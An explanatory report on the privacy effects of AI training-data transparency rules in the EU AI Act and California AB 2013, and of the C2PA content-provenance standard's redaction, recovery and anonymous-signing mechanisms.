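Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty has covered new models, including open-source ones, since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines on the same scale as those for breaking the marking rules.

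The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the template that providers must fill in. The template covers every stage of training, but generally not documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question.

| Source of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link or description; a general description of the others |
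| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of content, such as text or images |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages it scraped | The crawler's name and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of site and a list of the main domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with the model or on data from its other services, and which services |
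| Synthetic data | The AI models that produced it |
| Anything else | A description in prose |

A public dataset counts as large if it supplies more than 3% of the public data of one type, such as text. Providers report the total amount of each type in one of three broad bands. The highest band for text is more than 10 trillion tokens. The think tank Open Future, which had proposed precise figures, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had reduced the detail required. But precise totals would not help the people in the data, because they don't show whose photographs it includes.

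The Commission set the level of detail mainly by weighing transparency against trade secrets. It asks for little about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts and already know about them, but the people who appear in the data may not. If a photo agency licensed the picture of the nurses' strike to an AI company, the nurses would not have signed the contract, and the summary would not mention the agency.

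### Who could appear in a list of domains

The template requires the most detail about web domains. A provider must list the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that scraped 20 million domains would list two million, while a start-up that scraped the same number would list 1,000.

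MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports confusion about the scope of this rule. The template refers to 10% of "all domain names", which favours listing a tenth of the domains by number. "Top 10%" could also mean the few giant sites that together supply a tenth of the content, which would make the list far shorter.

A list that long would include some personal websites. Suppose the strike photographer keeps her portfolio at a domain that is her full name. Thousands of large pictures could easily rank it above millions of nearly empty sites. The entry would be personal data, since it names her and shows that an AI company copied her site. The harm to her is probably small because she has already published her name there, but someone who writes a little-read blog about surviving abuse might object to appearing in a searchable list.

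Suppose one of the nurses posts under a nickname on a small forum for people with a rare disease. Listing the forum's domain would reveal that the model may have learned from her posts, even though it would not name her. A colleague who guessed her nickname could then try to make the model repeat what she wrote. The list would also help data brokers find the forum.

The template gives some protection by requiring only the main domain, such as "example.com", and not individual pages. A blog hosted on a large platform is therefore covered by the platform's name. Naming only broad categories, such as "personal websites" and "health forums", would protect the photographer and the forum's members too. A provider could combine the two approaches by listing most domains and replacing the sensitive ones with a category and a count. It would have to find the sensitive ones first, and with millions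 of domains it would miss some.

Providers could also answer questions about particular domains. The European Commission recommends that they do this voluntarily for domains missing from the list, so that people with a legitimate interest can find out whether the provider scraped protected works there. The recommendation is mainly about copyright, so it might cover the nurse as the author of her posts, but it does not clearly cover her as a patient. Strangers could still ask about the forum, but they would need to know its name.

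### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, dated 2 September 2026, contains no list of domains. The field for that list instead describes kinds of site, including research repositories, government resources, "community and general-interest sites" and "region-specific portals". The only public dataset the summary names is Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages.

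Anthropic's July 2026 *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5 is similar. It mentions technical documentation, open-source software, reference works, document-sharing sites and maths sites. It also lists domains ending in .com, .org and .net, which does little to narrow down the sources. It names Common Crawl but doesn't identify the specialised datasets it mentions on GitHub and HuggingFace.

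Neither company is unusual in this. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026. None listed the specific websites the provider had crawled, according to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). A few categories do not seem to be enough, though the companies might defend them by citing the Commission's notice, which describes the list as being "in a summarised narrative form". The template itself calls for "a list" of domain names and suggests a downloadable file.

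The AI Accountability Lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now covers 80 summaries and lists 46 models that lack one. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the grades measure more than legal compliance, because the method treats optional fields as compulsory to reward providers who volunteer more. A high grade does not always mean that the public learns much. The image company Bria got an A for usefulness when its model used only licensed data, about which the template calls for very little information.

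The answers about user data are more helpful. Anthropic ticks "Yes" both for conversations with its models and for data from its other services. It says it may train on chats and coding sessions if users send feedback or otherwise allow it. OpenAI ticks "No" for interactions with the model and "Yes" for its other products, including ChatGPT, probably because the public could not use GPT-6 Astra before its release, while ChatGPT ran on earlier models. Someone who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained on people's chats. Both companies link to a page about their privacy settings, so users can act on this information, which identifies none of them.

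The summaries are much less informative about data from brokers and other private sources. The template calls for a description of the nature of the content in these datasets and gives personal data as an example. OpenAI describes its private datasets as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts", and Anthropic's description is just as general. Someone whose shopping records a broker had sold could not tell from these descriptions whether their records were included. The companies could disclose that a dataset contains shopping records without identifying any shopper.

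The summaries have no field specifically for stating whether the scraped pages contain personal data. OpenAI volunteers that it filters its training data to "reduce personal information", which implies that some remains, but does not say what kind. Anthropic's summary does not mention personal information in the training data.

The template also covers copyright more thoroughly than privacy. Providers must describe how they respect copyright holders who opt out of data mining, but they need not describe how they handle requests to erase personal data. They can do so in an optional box at the end, which both companies marked as not applicable. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), an assessment of an earlier OpenAI summary, likewise criticized it for not explaining how the company keeps its datasets up to date with user requests.

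### Finding out about one's own data

Suppose the nurse wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on her forum posts. In its summary, OpenAI says it collected web pages from about March 2013 to May 2026, including pages from community sites. Her posts may be among them, but she cannot tell from the summary.

Her next step would be a request under Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people ask a controller whether it processes their personal data and obtain a copy. OpenAI does not know her nickname, and Article 11 allows a company that cannot identify someone in its data to refuse the request unless the person supplies the missing information. She would therefore have to give OpenAI her nickname and the name of the forum, revealing that she has the disease. With a published list, she could have learned that OpenAI had scraped the forum without contacting anyone. Broad categories protect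 the forum's members from strangers, but they require any member who wants an answer to give up some privacy.

The Commission says the summary "may facilitate data subjects' rights" by putting the relevant information in one place, but it is not meant to replace the information that the GDPR requires. People may not get the details under the GDPR either, because companies that scrape the web may not have to notify them individually, and the companies' general notices can be as broad as their summaries. Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes material from freely available web pages and from datasets that the company buys or obtains through agreements. The nurse could read both the notice and the summary and still not know whether her posts were included.

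A copyright case before the Court of Justice shows what can happen to people who cannot prove that a company used their material. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice about both training and the chatbot's answers. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considered the training questions hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The opinion does not bind the Court. The nurse has one advantage over the publisher, a right to ask under the GDPR, but she too would struggle to bring a claim without an answer.

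Providers could give the nurse more help without exposing anyone. Common Crawl publishes its archive in dated releases, and the AI Accountability Lab criticises most providers for not stating which ones they used. If OpenAI named the releases it used, she could search them for the forum's address. Finding it would not prove that OpenAI trained on her posts, because the company filters the data first, but not finding it would rule out Common Crawl as their source. The releases are already public, so naming them would reveal almost nothing new about the people in them. Privacy is therefore not a convincing reason for a company to withhold this information, though it may have commercial reasons.

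The summary from the Swiss AI Initiative, which developed the Apertus models, shows that more detail is possible. Blankvoort and colleagues gave it full marks for the section on public datasets and recommended it as an example to other providers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Even a thorough review of the summaries would not answer the nurse's question, because the AI Office checks whether providers have completed the template properly, not whether they used a particular text.

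### California's question about personal information

California's law on training data, AB 2013, addresses personal information more directly. It requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets, covering 12 items (text available from FindLaw). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and is separate from the state's rules on marking AI output. It applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 that Californians can use, including free ones, with exceptions for certain security, aviation and defence systems.

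Two of these items concern privacy. Developers must disclose whether the datasets include personal information, as the state's consumer privacy law defines it, and whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying individuals. Other items include the sources or owners of the datasets, the collection period, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data.

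A model trained on much of the web has almost certainly been trained on personal information, and a summary that only confirms this does not reveal whose information it is or what kind. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that policies on disclosing AI training data pay too little attention to research on what makes disclosures effective. Disclosing whether personal information was used is more useful for specialised systems. If the developer of a program that drafts hospital letters says that it was, patients have a reason to ask whether their records were included. A regulator would also have a specific claim to challenge if the developer falsely said that it was not.

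The California law does not require a list of domains, so it avoids the problem of the patient forum. It could still expose a person who owns a dataset, such as a photographer who sold her archive to a developer. An earlier version of the bill was riskier because it would have required developers to publish "sample values" from their datasets, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A sample from a customer database could be someone's name or telephone number. The final law requires only the types of labels or the general characteristics of the data.

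Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged California's training data law in federal court under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Its Fifth Amendment claim is that the state would be taking its trade secrets. In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI needed to show that it was likely to win, but he wrote that it had shown only "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He found the trade secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

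xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The case was still pending in July, when a coalition of scholars and civil society groups supported the state in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, also filed a brief. It argued that laws of this kind can help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens, according to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). There seems to be no ruling on the appeal yet. If xAI eventually wins on trade secrets, developers might no longer have to name the sources of their datasets. It would be harder to argue that a yes or no about personal information is a trade secret.

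## The C2PA standard: optional fields, redaction and recovery

The European Union and California require companies to put provenance information in files but leave the file format to industry. The leading format for signed records is C2PA's. A C2PA record can be very short, and software can later delete most of its optional fields without breaking the signature. The edit list cannot be deleted this way, even if it describes a person the editor erased. A field removed from the file can also be recovered from a database.

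The current version of the standard is 2.4, from April 2026. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a July guide for organisations that want to adopt the standard, confirms this. The rules on manifests and redaction below come from version 2.3, published in January as C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026).

### What every manifest must contain

A standard manifest needs a claim, a signature and a hash that ties it to the picture, which C2PA calls a hard binding. It also needs an edit list showing whether the software created a new file or opened an existing one. The claim must name the software or device that wrote it and give the file an identifier. The signature must identify exactly one signer and include that signer's certificate and those of any intermediate authorities behind it.

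Most other fields are optional, including the location, the capture time, the phone's model, the thumbnail and the title. For the photograph of the nurses' strike, a minimal manifest would show that a named editing program had opened an existing picture. The program would also add the AI flag to comply with the marking rules. The manifest would identify the photographer only if the signer's certificate belonged to her alone.

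Each manifest also has its own random identifier, so the identifier does not link two pictures by the same person. Software may add up to 32 characters to identify itself. If a maker put a device's serial number there, every picture from that device could be linked.

Leaving out an optional field can shorten the time for which a manifest is valid. C2PA encourages software to get a trusted timestamp, which is an independent service's confirmation of when the signature existed. Without one, the manifest stops being valid when the signing certificate expires. A photographer who does not want to publish the time must therefore accept a record that may not last. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot programme that validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They blame such failures partly on expired certificates.

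The claim has two lists of assertions. The signer vouches for those in the "created" list but not for those in the "gathered" list, which is for information from elsewhere, such as a caption someone typed. A photographer's name exposes her just as much in the gathered list, but there the signature is no evidence that the name is correct.

### Why version 2.0 left people out

Version 2.0, which removed people and organisations from the core standard in January 2024, also introduced the C2PA Trust List, a default list of authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software.

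The two changes are related. Readers decide whether to believe a record mainly by who signed it, and C2PA can test whether a camera or an editing program meets its requirements, but not whether a photographer is honest. Confirming a photographer's identity is also a different job from inspecting a product. C2PA's version history explains the change in terms of trust and does not mention privacy, but it helps privacy because records made under the core standard no longer need to name anyone. The change also spared C2PA a dispute among its users. The World Privacy Forum reports that some users want creators' identities always attached to their work, while some creators do not want anyone to identify them.

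A manifest can still include an identity assertion as an add-on, defined by a separate specification such as CAWG's. The assertion can refer to a named person, a pseudonym, an anonymous author or a device. The core standard no longer defines how to express identity, so, as C2PA notes in its security considerations, the reliability of the information depends on that specification.

People can still sign with their own certificates. C2PA recommends that checking software let users add more trust lists, and allows it to let them keep an "address book" of signers they trust. Readers who have not added the photographer would see that her record is intact but that she is not on a trusted list. None of the signature methods C2PA permits hides the signer's certificate.

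### Redacting a location

Suppose the photographer receives threats and wants to remove her coordinates from the strike photograph. Her phone stored them in a metadata assertion, and the phone's claim contains that assertion's hash. Her software redacts the assertion in five steps.

1. It finds the assertion's address inside the file.
2. It deletes the assertion, or keeps the labelled container and replaces the contents with zeros.
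3. It leaves the phone's claim and signature unchanged. The claim still contains the deleted assertion's hash, so the signature still matches.
4. It writes a new manifest, whose claim lists the address of the deleted assertion. C2PA strongly recommends adding a "redacted" entry to the new edit list too.
5. It signs the new manifest.

When validation software finds that the phone's assertion is missing, it looks for the address in the later claim. If the address is there, the software accepts the omission. If not, it reports tampering.

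Because the pixels have not changed, the new manifest is an "update manifest", which contains no new hash of the picture and no thumbnail. The only actions it may record are editing metadata, opening, publishing and redacting.

Adobe's *c2pa 0.83.0* (2026), a free software library, includes an example program that signs a photograph of the Earth from Apollo 17 with a location and a camera model. The program then redacts them, gives the presence of personal information as the reason, and confirms that the file still counts as trusted. The location and camera model disappear together because they are in the same assertion, and redaction removes the whole assertion. To keep the camera model as evidence while removing the location, the camera would have to store them in separate assertions from the start, which the standard allows.

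The standard allows people other than the record's maker to redact it. The newspaper could therefore remove the photographer's location to protect her, but a propagandist could also remove a location that contradicts his caption. For this reason, the standard keeps the removal visible. The address in the later claim includes the assertion's label, so readers can see what type of information is missing and judge whether removing it was acceptable. According to C2PA, version 2.3 also lets users see more specific details about redactions. This visibility has a drawback for the photographer, because an official who sees that someone removed personal information learns that there was something to hide.

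| Item | Where it sits | Can software redact it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Location, phone model | Metadata assertion | Yes, along with everything else in that assertion |
| Thumbnail | Thumbnail assertion | Yes |
| Link to the source file | Ingredient assertion | Yes |
| Edit list | Actions assertion | No |
| Hash of the picture | Hard binding | No |
| Title, file identifier, software name | Claim | No |
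| Certificate | Signature | No |

C2PA prohibits redacting the edit list because readers need it to understand the picture's history, and the hash because they need it to check that nobody has changed the file. But an edit list can contain free text, such as a note that the program removed a man in a green jacket. Once the program has signed that note, nobody can redact it. The safest solution is for software makers to record only the type of operation in the edit list, without describing people.

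The photographer can go further and have the phone's entire manifest removed. C2PA calls source files ingredients, and the editing program's manifest refers to the phone's manifest through an ingredient assertion. If she redacts that assertion and nothing else refers to the phone's manifest, the software must remove that manifest. This deletes the phone's edit list, thumbnail and location, along with the evidence that a phone captured the scene. The editing program's own edit list remains.

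Redaction may fail on files from older software. Older types of ingredient assertion link a file to its source through a hash of the source's whole manifest. Redacting part of that manifest changes the hash, so the link fails its check. Only the newest type can refer to the manifest's signature instead.

### Guessing a deleted value

After a redaction, the deleted assertion's hash remains in the phone's claim. Although a hash can't be reversed to recover the data, anyone can guess the data, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. This works well when there are few possibilities.

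Suppose the assertion contains only the name of the hospital, and the city has 20 hospitals. A pursuer knows the assertion's format from other pictures taken with the same model of phone. He writes out the assertion 20 times, once for each hospital, and hashes each version. If the hash of the St Mary's version matches the hash in the claim, the photographer was at St Mary's.

Coordinates are not much safer. If the phone rounds them to ten metres, a city ten kilometres across has 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, possible positions. A laptop can compute millions of hashes a second, so it can try every position almost immediately. At one-metre precision there are 100 million positions, and trying them all might take a minute. The search becomes harder if the same assertion contains other details the pursuer does not know, because he has to guess them all at once.

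The solution is a salt, a string of 16 or 32 random bytes that the software adds to the assertion before hashing it. The pursuer must then guess both the hospital and the salt. A 16-byte salt has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer making a billion billion guesses a second would need around 200 trillion years to try every salt with each of the 20 hospitals.

Salt has been available since version 1.1, in 2022, but it is optional. The phone must add it before signing, because the signed claim contains the assertion's hash at that point. A photographer therefore cannot protect an unsalted location afterwards. Software that deletes the location must also delete the salt, which is stored in the part of the assertion that holds its label. The rule that lets software keep this labelled container provides only for replacing the contents, so a program that followed it literally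 could leave the salt behind. The pursuer would then need only 20 guesses again. Deleting the whole assertion avoids this.

Encryption is an alternative to deletion. C2PA allows custom assertions with encrypted data, so the newspaper could hold the key to the coordinates and use them if someone disputed the picture, while everyone else would see only that an encrypted field existed. A cryptographic proof that the picture comes from the right city could hide the exact position even from the newspaper.

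### What survives a careful edit

The same information often appears in several places, and redacting one copy leaves the others. C2PA recommends that software copy ordinary metadata, such as the location in the phone's Exif data, into a signed assertion where possible. If the photographer redacts the signed copy, the Exif copy may remain. Deleting the Exif copy as well can change data that the picture's hash covers. If it does, her software must write a standard manifest with a new hash instead of an update manifest.

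To make such deletions easier, the standard lets a device leave parts of a file out of the hash. The location in Golaszewski and colleagues' test picture from a Pixel phone was left out in this way, which lets the photographer delete the coordinates but also lets a forger replace them. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend protecting the entire file and using additional signatures to handle redactions.

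If the photographer blurs the nurses' faces, stored thumbnails could still show them. The phone may have saved one when she took the picture, and the editing program may have added one of the source file. She can redact both, but only if she knows they exist, and she will not see them in a viewer that displays only the final picture.

Ingredient records can also link pictures to each other. If a source file has no manifest but contains XMP, a common metadata format, C2PA requires software to use the identifiers already in the XMP. Two pictures made from the same source could then contain the same identifier, even if the photographer published one under her name and the other anonymously.

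Titles are a particular risk because they may be in the claim, and redaction works only on assertions. If the editing program writes the file name into the claim as the title, the photographer's name in "strike-jane-doe.jpg" could not be redacted.

The hash of the original can't be deleted, so it also links the published picture to her phone. If the police seize the phone and find the original photograph, the phone's manifest in that file will have the same identifier and picture hash as the earlier manifest inside the published version. This match is strong evidence that the anonymous picture came from her phone, even though she removed the location, the phone's model and the thumbnail.

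Times can be equally hard to remove. A signature need not include a time, but a phone can add a "claimed time of signing", which nobody can remove without breaking the signature. If the phone signs each picture as it takes it, that time is also the moment of capture, and redacting the capture time from the metadata achieves little. But people can remove or replace a trusted timestamp without detection, as Golaszewski and colleagues found, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. This is a security flaw, although it would let the photographer remove a time that endangers her. The update manifest may also have a timestamp, which shows roughly when she decided to hide something.

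### Checks that reveal the reader

Checking a record can reveal information about the person who checks it. Certification authorities sometimes revoke a certificate before it expires, for example after someone steals its key. The reader's software can check whether a certificate has been revoked by querying the authority through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The authority then learns the reader's internet address, the certificate and the time of the query. If only one phone uses that certificate, the authority learns that someone is looking at a picture from that phone.

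C2PA makes these checks optional because of this risk. It prefers that the signing software check the certificate's status when it signs and store the answer in the manifest, so that readers do not have to ask. This protects readers, but the stored answer does not show whether the authority revoked the certificate after signing.

Golaszewski and colleagues consider this a bad tradeoff. In November 2025 Nikon revoked the certificate of a Z6 III camera after Adam Horshack demonstrated how to make the camera sign an AI image. Months later, one checking tool reported the picture's signature as valid and another as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The researchers argue that revocation checks should be compulsory and that C2PA has prohibited the more private method, a revocation list. The reader's software downloads a list of all revoked certificates and searches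 it locally, so the authority does not learn which picture the reader is checking. The list could become long if every phone had its own certificate, but this seems a smaller problem than accepting forged pictures or telling an authority what people read.

Manifests can also refer to data on outside servers. In its security considerations, C2PA warns that an attacker could host such data and record the IP addresses of everyone whose software fetches it. C2PA adds that this could put lives at risk in countries that prosecute people for viewing certain content. An attacker could also frame someone by hiding a banned image as an ingredient in a harmless one. The victim would see only the harmless image while their software fetched data about the banned one.

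C2PA's defence is that software can validate a manifest without fetching outside data. That protects readers only if software makers also keep their products from fetching the data automatically for display. C2PA recommends encrypted connections for such data but permits unencrypted ones, which let others on the network see exactly what the reader's software requests.

### Why platforms strip everything

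Social media platforms usually make copies of each uploaded picture in several sizes and drop the metadata. Dropping it saves space, simplifies processing, and protects people who do not know that their phone stored the coordinates of their home in the file. But it also removes the AI flag and the signature, so viewers lose the information that the marking rules are meant to give them.

The standard makes it hard to delete one field secretly but easy to delete the whole manifest. If a single assertion is changed, it no longer matches its recorded hash, but a file stripped of its manifest looks the same as a file that never had one. C2PA acknowledges that the core design does not protect against complete removal. For someone in danger, removing the manifest is therefore simpler than redacting it, and also removes the edit list, the titles and the hash of the original.

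Readers may trust her less, however. C2PA's deployment guidance advises organisations to treat content with missing or invalid records "cautiously", and the World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of C2PA metadata can count against a picture. This disadvantages photographers who have good reasons for removing the metadata. Its absence is also weak evidence of deception while so many platforms strip it from genuine pictures.

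A platform could redact the location and keep the AI flag instead. Resizing changes the picture's hash, so the platform would have to write and sign a new manifest that refers to the uploaded file as its source. The platform would also need a certificate from an authority on the C2PA Trust List for readers to see the result as trusted by default. According to C2PA, 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance programme by 14 May 2026, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. LinkedIn and YouTube already display C2PA records. From January, California will require large platforms to preserve system data where technically feasible, which gives them a reason to separate the fields.

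### How a deleted record comes back

C2PA addresses the stripping of manifests with what it calls Durable Content Credentials. A reader's software uses a watermark or a fingerprint to retrieve a copy of the manifest that the editing program stored in a repository. This kind of lookup restored the photojournalist Alice's credit line.

The hash in the recovered manifest will not match the platform's resized copy. The watermark or fingerprint, which C2PA calls a soft binding, shows only that the copy probably comes from the signed picture. C2PA therefore prohibits using a soft binding in place of a hash, and since version 2.2 software can record that it recovered a manifest this way. A wrong match can affect privacy as well as accuracy. If two photographers stood side by side outside the hospital, a fingerprint search might match one's picture to the other's record and attach the wrong name.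 C2PA also acknowledges that people can sometimes remove or fake watermarks.

Recovery is useful when a fraudster has stripped the AI flag from a fake, but it can endanger a photographer by restoring information she removed to protect herself. Suppose the program stores a manifest with her coordinates on Monday. On Tuesday she receives threats, redacts the location and sends the new file to the newspaper. A social media platform then strips that file's metadata. When a reader's software looks up the picture, it receives Monday's manifest, including the coordinates. The list of redactions was in Tuesday's manifest, which the platform deleted, so the software cannot detect that she had withdrawn the location.

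She could ask the repository's operator to replace Monday's manifest with the redacted one. This works if she knows every repository that has a copy and each operator agrees. Removing the watermark would not be enough, because anyone can recompute a fingerprint from the picture. The best protection is to remove the location before the program stores anything. An operator could also accept only manifests without personal information. A lookup would then restore the AI flag and the name of the program but not the photographer's location.

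The standard's rules for combining pictures can also bring back redacted information. Suppose a designer makes a collage from the redacted photograph and an older copy that still has the location. Both files contain the phone's manifest under the same identifier, but the contents differ. C2PA requires the software to keep both versions and give one a new identifier, so the collage contains the location that the photographer had removed.

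### Safeguards that depend on software makers

C2PA's security considerations list three ways to protect personal information: redaction, encryption, and optional identity assertions that can be pseudonymous or anonymous. But they state that C2PA "does not specify guarantees of confidentiality of personal information". Whether the photographer gets these protections depends on the companies that make her phone and editing program.

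C2PA has weakened its wording on creators' and publishers' control over the provenance record. An earlier edition of its specification stated that they "always have control" over what the record includes. A later edition, *Content Credentials*, only "strongly encouraged" software makers to let them control "certain provenance data". The later wording is more realistic, since a specification cannot force a company to offer these controls.

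The World Privacy Forum raised this problem in September 2025, in a review by Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon based mainly on version 2.1 of the C2PA specifications. They found that the specifications provide for redaction and call for an opt-in design, but that products could override these protections. C2PA's own assessment of possible harms, which Kaye and Dixon cite, includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech.

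They also report that only members of C2PA's steering committee, who pay $27,000, can approve final specifications. Adobe can easily afford that, but it is probably too much for a small group that trains activists to film the police.

C2PA's deployment guidance gives some support to the concern about opt-in. It advises organisations to ask whether a tool adds records automatically, "without relying on individuals to enable a setting". This makes sense for a government press office that publishes AI-generated images, because an employee could forget to mark one. But if the newspaper set up its photographers' software this way, they would lose that choice. The newspaper could instead make the AI flag automatic and leave names and locations to the photographer.

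The conformance programme is the obvious place to test such settings. C2PA describes a pass as an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly and meets a minimum level of security. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relies largely on companies' own reports, does not examine the product's functionality or source code, and sets no security requirements for checking software. A photographer who redacts her location therefore has little independent assurance that her program has deleted every copy or used salt.

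Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA is promising but not ready for journalism or legal evidence. C2PA accepts in its security considerations that the specification may have unforeseen flaws and that its work on threats is unfinished. C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro, but the researchers say version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

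## Signing content without naming the signer

Redaction cannot remove the signer's certificate from a C2PA record, so a photographer who signs with her own certificate leaves it in every picture she signs. Several methods can hide her among other signers, and Google already uses one in its Pixel 10 phones. Prototype methods would hide her even from her own news agency, but current C2PA software cannot read the results. These methods also make it harder to stop someone who abuses a signing key.

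### An agency that does not want to know

WITNESS (2022) gives the example of a human rights defender who films a war crime with a C2PA camera. The signed record helps show that the video is unedited, but it could also lead the perpetrators to the person who filmed it.

The photographer in Paquin's example wants to show that she is affiliated with a news agency that prefers not to know who she is. Suppose the agency has 200 photographers. Ideally, her signature would prove that one of the 200 signed this exact picture without revealing to anyone, including the agency, which one.

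Paquin also describes signers with other needs. A whistleblower signs a recording with a credential from their employer, but the employer must not be able to trace the recording to them. An artist like Banksy wants the public to recognise all their work as coming from one person without learning who that person is.

### How a certificate without a name identifies its owner

A certificate contains a serial number and a public key, which readers' software uses to check signatures. Both stay the same for as long as a photographer uses the certificate, so her pictures can be linked to one another even if it does not name her. If she signs 300 pictures with it and one carries her credit line, anyone who collects them can attribute the other 299 to her.

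Signers normally use the same certificate for many files. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a page from the certificate seller SSL.com, advertises a free one-year certificate with 10,000 trusted timestamps, enough for 10,000 pictures that could be linked through that certificate. *Signing Right Away* (2025), a proposal for more secure cameras, would have each device sign with its own private key. The signature is good evidence that a real camera took the picture, but it also links the picture to everything else signed with that key.

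Organisations can also be identified by a signature that omits their name. WITNESS's July 2026 report *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, quoted at length in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, describes a hypothetical human rights group that leaves its name out of footage from a conflict zone but signs it with the same tool it uses for its public archive. A government finds the tool's signature in both places and can identify the group because so few people in the region use that tool. Privacy engineers call the people who could have produced a record its anonymity set. If a signature points to "one of 200 photographers" but the other 199 were in another country that day, the anonymity set contains only one person.

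The table lists the main remedies, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Method | What readers learn | Who can still identify the photographer | Change to C2PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared organisational key | The agency signed | The agency, if it records who sent each picture | None |
| Pseudonymous certificate | One unnamed person signed all these pictures | Anyone who connects one of the pictures to her | None |
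| Single-use certificates | An approved device or member signed | The issuer, if it keeps records | None |
| Group signature | A member of the group signed | The group's manager | New signature type |
| Ring signature | Someone on a list of keys signed | Nobody, from the signature alone | New signature type |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Someone with a valid certificate signed | Nobody, from the proof alone | New signature type and field |

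### Shared keys and pseudonyms

With a shared organisational key, the photographer sends her picture to the agency, whose server confirms that she is a member and signs the picture with the agency's key. Readers see the agency's certificate and cannot tell the 200 photographers apart, but the agency can if its server records who uploaded what. It could delete these records, though she would have to trust it to do so, and a court might order it to start keeping them. The server should also remove the manifest her phone wrote, or the phone's certificate will stay in the file.

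The agency could instead give every photographer a copy of the key, so that they sign on their own phones without sending anything to its server. But a thief who extracted the key from one phone could then sign anything as the agency, and revoking the key would stop all 200 photographers from signing. The certificate policy that IPTC sets for news publishers also requires rules on the secure handling of keys, and a reported breach of those rules must lead to revocation. Copying one key onto 200 phones would be hard to reconcile with this policy.

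Under the same policy, the certification authority must check that the publisher is a real, registered organisation. The agency's certificate is therefore good evidence of affiliation, but only for readers whose software recognises it. Quinn (2025) noted in a presentation for IPTC that each software maker decides whether to support trust lists other than C2PA's own.

A photographer can make a pseudonymous certificate without an agency or an authority. She generates a key, writes a certificate for it under an invented name or none, and signs the certificate herself. She then publishes it on a website, where readers can download it to check that the same person signed each picture. This costs almost nothing and suits the artist, but Paquin's photographer needs to prove that she belongs to an agency, and a certificate she wrote herself cannot do that. The certificate also links a photographer's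 pictures by design, so each new one adds a place and a time to her profile. WITNESS warns that a government could map an activist photographer's movements over months by collecting published records, even if no single file contains anything sensitive.

### One certificate for each picture

Because a reused key links pictures, the obvious solution is to use each key once. The photographer's software generates a new key for each picture, gets a certificate for it and signs the picture. No two of her pictures then share a key or a certificate serial number.

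The agency could run its own certification authority and issue these certificates to its members, which would also prove their affiliation. Paquin, in an earlier draft of *C2PA Signer Privacy*, considers this hard to deploy because it complicates key management. If 200 photographers each take 500 pictures a day, the agency has to issue 100,000 certificates a day. Because it issues each one to a particular member, it can also look up later who received it, unless it keeps no record.

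The European Union's digital identity wallet has the same weakness. In a presentation on the wallet, Lehmann calls issuing one-time credentials in batches "expensive & cumbersome". Batch issuance stops two services from discovering that they share a user, but it does not stop the issuer and a service from working together to trace a user.

### How Google's Pixel 10 does it

Google has built single-use certificates into a mass-market phone. Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain the design in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, an article on Google's security blog.

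1. The phone generates a new key pair inside its Titan M2 security chip, which is built to resist attempts to extract the private key.
2. Android produces an attestation, a signed statement about the phone. It shows that the chip created the key, that the phone is genuine and started an approved version of Android, how recent its security updates are, and which app asked for the key.
3. Google's certification authority checks the attestation and issues a certificate for the public key.
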